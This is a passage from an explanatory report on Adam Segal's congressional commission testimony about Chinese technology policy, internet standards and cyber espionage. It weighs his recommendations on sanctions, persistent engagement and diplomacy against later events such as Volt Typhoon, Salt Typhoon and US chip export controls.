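Chinese investment in the United States has been negligible since 2018, according to Brian Reissaus, a former senior CFIUS official who testified at the 2025 hearing. FIRRMA may have contributed, but Reissaus said that Chinese investment was also historically low worldwide, which an American law cannot fully explain. The number of companies withdrawing and refiling their CFIUS notices reached a record between 2021 and 2023, and Reissaus inferred that the delays were increasingly falling on investors from allied countries. If so, the United States has done itself some of the harm Segal warned about, though through investment rather than research.

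The Commerce Department's October 2022 restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are the best test of Segal's view on unilateral controls. The United States initially acted alone, but Dutch and Japanese companies also made essential equipment, so it pressed their governments to join in. Both introduced their own controls in 2023. This supports Segal's claim that the United States needed its partners, and the effort to recruit them went better than he had expected.

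The controls did not keep China out of advanced AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the 2022 limits. An American company had supplied the chips under rules too loose to stop it, whereas Segal had expected China to get around controls by buying from other countries. The US government later relaxed its policy, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

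Segal's prediction that the AI systems of the United States and China would become tightly integrated looks weaker. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. His argument that separation would harm the United States could still be right, since governments can choose to separate despite the harm.

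## What did he tell the Commission in 2020 and 2022 about global standards and cyber threats?

Segal's two most recent known testimonies were to the Commission. In 2020 he wrote about China's influence on technical standards and the rules of the internet, and in 2022 he discussed how to respond to Chinese hacking. By then he no longer expected the United States to persuade Beijing to stop stealing commercial secrets. He wanted it to disrupt the hackers, punish those who gained from the thefts, and protect likely victims better.

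### Standards and internet rules

Technical standards are shared specifications that let different companies' products work together. Commissioners worried that Beijing was using the bodies that write these standards to spread its ideas about the internet. The main idea is "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each government should control the internet within its borders.

Segal thought China could now offer other countries a model for governing data and cybersecurity, as the United States and Europe already did. *China's Cyber Capabilities*, a chapter of the Commission's 2022 annual report, quotes him as saying that the Chinese model rejects the idea that liberal democracies' balance between individual rights and state authority is universal. But he thought the World Internet Conference, which China has hosted since 2014 to promote its views, had lost prestige. The heads of Apple, Cisco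 and Google spoke there in 2017, but most foreign technology companies later sent only their country heads.

In 2020, Segal recommended a cyberspace bureau at the State Department, which the department was already planning. A Senate-confirmed official would lead it and report to the secretary or deputy secretary. He also wanted Congress to order the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study where the government could do more to help companies set standards for emerging technologies.

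Commissioners asked the three witnesses on Segal's panel which standards bodies should concern Congress most. In written answers printed in the Commission's 2020 record, Segal named only one, an international subcommittee on AI. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council advised against any shortlist, because new technologies keep producing new standards and bodies. Ray Bowen, an analyst at the firm Pointe Bello, wanted NIST to have the power to limit how far American standards organisations work with foreign ones. Segal proposed something much milder. He thought NIST probably had the authority it needed, though he said he was no expert on the agency.

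He was also calm about "new IP", a proposal from Huawei and other Chinese organisations to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The *Financial Times* had reported it as a new standard for the internet's core technology. Segal had not seen the submission, but he cited Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor, who considered it closer to a press release than a real standard. Segal added that abandoning protocols already used worldwide would be costly for Chinese companies too.

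He was more critical of American diplomacy. He wrote that Washington warned other countries at the UN about Chinese and Russian proposals but offered no real alternative to governments that wanted help with online threats. He recommended spending significant sums to help those governments build their own capacity. He also conceded that many people now accepted a large role for governments in making the internet fit a society's norms and values. That makes cyber sovereignty harder to argue against, since the dispute becomes how much control is too much.

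### Why he thought diplomacy had failed

When Segal testified in February 2022, the United States had spent almost a decade trying to change Chinese behaviour through talks, UN agreements and criminal charges. In his prepared statement, printed in the Commission's hearing record, *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), he judged that more diplomacy would have little effect.

China had accepted several norms at the UN in 2015, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Talks then stalled over how existing international law applied, especially the right of self-defence against a cyber attack. China and Russia wanted a new treaty and said that discussing the laws of war would militarise cyberspace. The United States thought a treaty would be unenforceable. Segal expected Beijing to hold its position, and he thought the UN talks were better at defining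 acceptable behaviour among allies than at restraining adversaries.

The two governments also disagreed about which kinds of spying were legitimate. Washington accepts espionage for national security but objects to hacking companies for commercial gain. When Chinese hackers were suspected of stealing the US government's personnel records, for example, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Segal told the Commission that Beijing had never accepted this distinction, and that several close American allies also spied for economic advantage.

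Segal had become more sceptical about the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. The security company FireEye recorded a fall in break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked, from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but the decline seemed to have started before the agreement. Segal suggested that Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have been moving the work from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency. Or it may have resumed hacking because American tariffs and technology restrictions left it little reason to comply. He did not choose between these explanations, although only the second implies that the agreement did much to reduce hacking.

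Public accusations had not worked either. Segal listed eight sets of charges that the United States brought against Chinese hackers between 2014 and July 2021, and most of the defendants will never appear in an American court. Adam Kozy, an independent analyst on an earlier panel, said one group had paused for barely two weeks after its members were charged.

More allies were joining the accusations against China, but cautiously. After a hacking campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems, the European Union took almost two years to impose travel restrictions on two of the accused. When the United States blamed China in July 2021 for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email software, NATO joined in for the first time, but only acknowledged its members' statements. Segal thought joint accusations helped bind allies together and might eventually lead to joint sanctions. He expected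 most allies to remain reluctant to punish China because they feared retaliation and had other business with it.

### Disrupting the hackers

Segal wanted the United States to rely partly on "persistent engagement", a 2018 military strategy. Under it, US Cyber Command tries to disrupt hackers at their source, including on foreign networks, instead of waiting for an attack. Supporters expect this to make hacking harder and, over time, to help each side learn what the other will tolerate.

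He had little evidence that the strategy would work against China. Most public accounts of it concerned Russian influence operations, and he could cite only a suggestion by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, that operations against China were under way.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who testified alongside him, had found no public reports of American attacks on the Chinese military's hacking capabilities. Chinese theft had increased since 2018, and she concluded that either the strategy or its implementation was not working. She also said Cyber Command was short of people. Its main force had about 6,000 personnel, compared with estimates of up to 60,000 for the Chinese military. The American force had to both counter everyday spying and prepare for a war, and Segal did not say which should come first.

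Schneider still wanted more operations against hackers, but with clearer limits. Unlike Segal, she proposed that the United States promise not to be the first to launch the most dangerous cyber attacks, such as those that cause violence against civilians or threaten control of nuclear weapons.

### Punishing those who profit

Because charging hackers did Beijing so little harm, Segal recommended that the Treasury sanction companies, universities, researchers and other individuals who benefited from the theft of American intellectual property. The Commerce Department could also block sales of American technology to companies that benefited. The government already had the power to sanction those who profit from cyber theft, under an executive order Obama issued in 2015, and mainly had to decide whether to use it.

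Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler asked whether the government kept a catalogue of stolen intellectual property. Segal doubted it, though he had once heard of an intelligence study of the thefts' impact. He had been told that the study was not very good and was never really released. American indictments sometimes named the hackers but rarely the beneficiaries, and naming the beneficiaries might expose valuable intelligence sources. His clearest example of a Chinese company profiting was the theft of software from American Superconductor, which involved an insider and no hacking.

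This is a serious practical problem for his proposal. Commissioner Derek Scissors suggested encouraging companies to investigate by making it easier for them to win government action against whoever had gained. Commissioner Michael Wessel recalled that US Steel had brought a trade case but could not use evidence from law enforcement and intelligence. Segal thought private security companies might be able to release similar evidence with fewer legal difficulties, but said officials would have to weigh the harm to intelligence work case by case.

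Carolyn Bartholomew, who co-chaired the hearing, asked what penalties might dissuade China from stealing at all. "I don't think we're ever going to dissuade them," Segal answered. He said export controls had badly damaged Huawei, which showed that Washington could hurt a Chinese company, but China had gained too much from theft for the United States to impose penalties severe and widespread enough to stop it. He agreed with Schneider that the better aim was to make stealing harder. On this view, sanctions can reduce what particular companies gain, but they are unlikely to change Chinese policy.

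### Defence and supply chains

Segal wanted the government to help small companies defend themselves, especially start-ups in AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and telecommunications. China's technology plans made them likely targets, but they often did not know it or could not afford good security. He also wanted stronger counterintelligence to identify which companies and sectors were under threat.

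Neil Jenkins of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which security companies share information, offered a more detailed plan for defence. He wanted operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government. He also supported a proposal to identify the most important infrastructure and require its owners to certify their security in return for government help and some protection from lawsuits.

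The witnesses disagreed about the risk from Chinese-made equipment. Wessel worried that the Pentagon had bought Lenovo computers and other Chinese products. Segal considered this a real but lesser risk, because a spy agency cannot easily ensure that a tampered device reaches the right office, and Chinese hackers were already getting in easily by other means. Schneider thought the worst vulnerability the military could have was a hidden flaw in something such as the electronics of a whole fleet of aircraft. Their answers are compatible, because Segal was mostly discussing how spies usually get in, while Schneider was discussing what could lose a war.

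### Talks between cyber operators

Although Segal had little hope for diplomacy on espionage, he wanted the two militaries to talk about avoiding accidental escalation. He was particularly worried about cyber attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. In the talks, the two sides could arrange points of contact for a crisis and explain how they conduct cyber operations.

He wanted the Chinese army to send people who run cyber operations, rather than the foreign affairs officers it had previously sent. When the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its cyber doctrine in 2014, the Chinese did not reciprocate.

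Commissioner Randall Schriver had seen similar attempts to bring ships' officers together fail because supervisors kept the Chinese participants to a script. Segal said he had included the recommendation "with the expectation that it would probably fail". He still thought it worth trying because the danger was so great and Chinese analysts no longer saw the United States as much more vulnerable than China. If Chinese leaders now felt vulnerable too, they might be more interested in talking.

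### What the Commission recommended

In the cyber chapter of its 2022 report, the Commission made four recommendations to Congress, two of which resemble Segal's. One was to create a list of Chinese companies that had benefited from coerced or stolen intellectual property, which the Treasury and Commerce Departments could use to ban investment and deny export licences for five years. This is close to Segal's proposal to punish beneficiaries.

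The Commission also wanted the Treasury to ban investment in, and other financial dealings with, Chinese entities that had taken part in state-backed hacking. Like Segal, it included individuals and universities as well as companies. But its proposal covered intelligence collection as well as commercial theft, so it would also punish spying that Washington normally regards as fair.

The similarities are not good evidence that Segal changed the commissioners' minds. Fiedler argued during the hearing for penalties on companies that use stolen technology, and Scissors said he had worked on and off for about eight years on identifying beneficiaries. Segal may have strengthened a view that some commissioners already held.

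A third recommendation, on critical infrastructure, follows Jenkins much more closely. It includes help for some small and medium-sized companies, which Segal had wanted, but would also make security plans a condition of certain government grants to small businesses. The fourth, on a subject Segal had not discussed, is for a catalogue of Chinese surveillance and emergency communications equipment used by state and local governments.

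The Commission cited Segal mainly on Chinese internet diplomacy, and it misstated his view of espionage. According to the chapter, he argued that China was unlikely to stop stealing commercial secrets unless the United States imposed greater consequences. His 2022 testimony does not include that condition, and his answer to Bartholomew contradicts it. The chapter therefore makes him sound more hopeful about the Commission's preferred remedy than he was.

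### The incident-reporting law and the cyberspace bureau

On 15 March 2022, less than a month after the hearing, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires operators to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Jenkins, not Segal, had urged Congress to "move forward" with reporting requirements, so he was supporting an existing effort. The law does address the corporate silence that Segal had complained about in 2011.

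The duty to report begins only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft in April 2024, and in 2025 it moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

The State Department opened its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. A Senate-confirmed ambassador led the bureau and initially reported to the deputy secretary, much as Segal had recommended in 2020. But the department's plans predated his testimony, so the similarity is weak evidence that he influenced the design. He later worked for the bureau.

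In 2020 a commissioner asked which under secretary should oversee the work. Segal chose the one for political affairs, so that technical and economic concerns would not crowd out politics and human rights. This conflicted somewhat with his wish for the bureau's head to report to someone more senior. In a 2025 reorganisation the department put the bureau under its economic under secretary, contrary to his advice. It also created a separate Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose work includes cyber security.

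### How his assessment has held up

Segal told the Commission in 2022 that, according to public testimony, Chinese hackers had mapped American pipelines, power grids and transport systems for possible attacks during a war. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. They also said the group had been inside some of the organisations for at least five years, so those break-ins predated the hearing.

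Segal was right about the danger, but he raised it only in answer to a question, and most of his recommendations dealt with commercial theft. Sanctions on companies that profit from theft do little against a group preparing for sabotage, because it has no stolen product to sell. Jenkins's proposals for infrastructure were more relevant.

The same is true of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign revealed in 2024. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected call records and some communications of senior political figures. This was political espionage, which the United States also conducts. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. Security agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, jointly named three Chinese companies that they said had helped. The coalition for public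 accusations had therefore survived, as Segal had hoped.

Sanctions have proved harder, even for Washington. The Treasury sanctioned one of the three companies in January 2025, but that December the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security because it wanted to protect a trade truce with China. Segal had expected economic interests to hold back America's allies, but he said less about the possibility that they would also hold back the United States.

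His view that talks can be useful without changing Chinese policy also has a little support. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, had indirectly linked the infrastructure break-ins to American support for Taiwan. American officials took this as a tacit admission and a warning. But the remarks came from a foreign ministry official, not from the military operators Segal had wanted in such talks.
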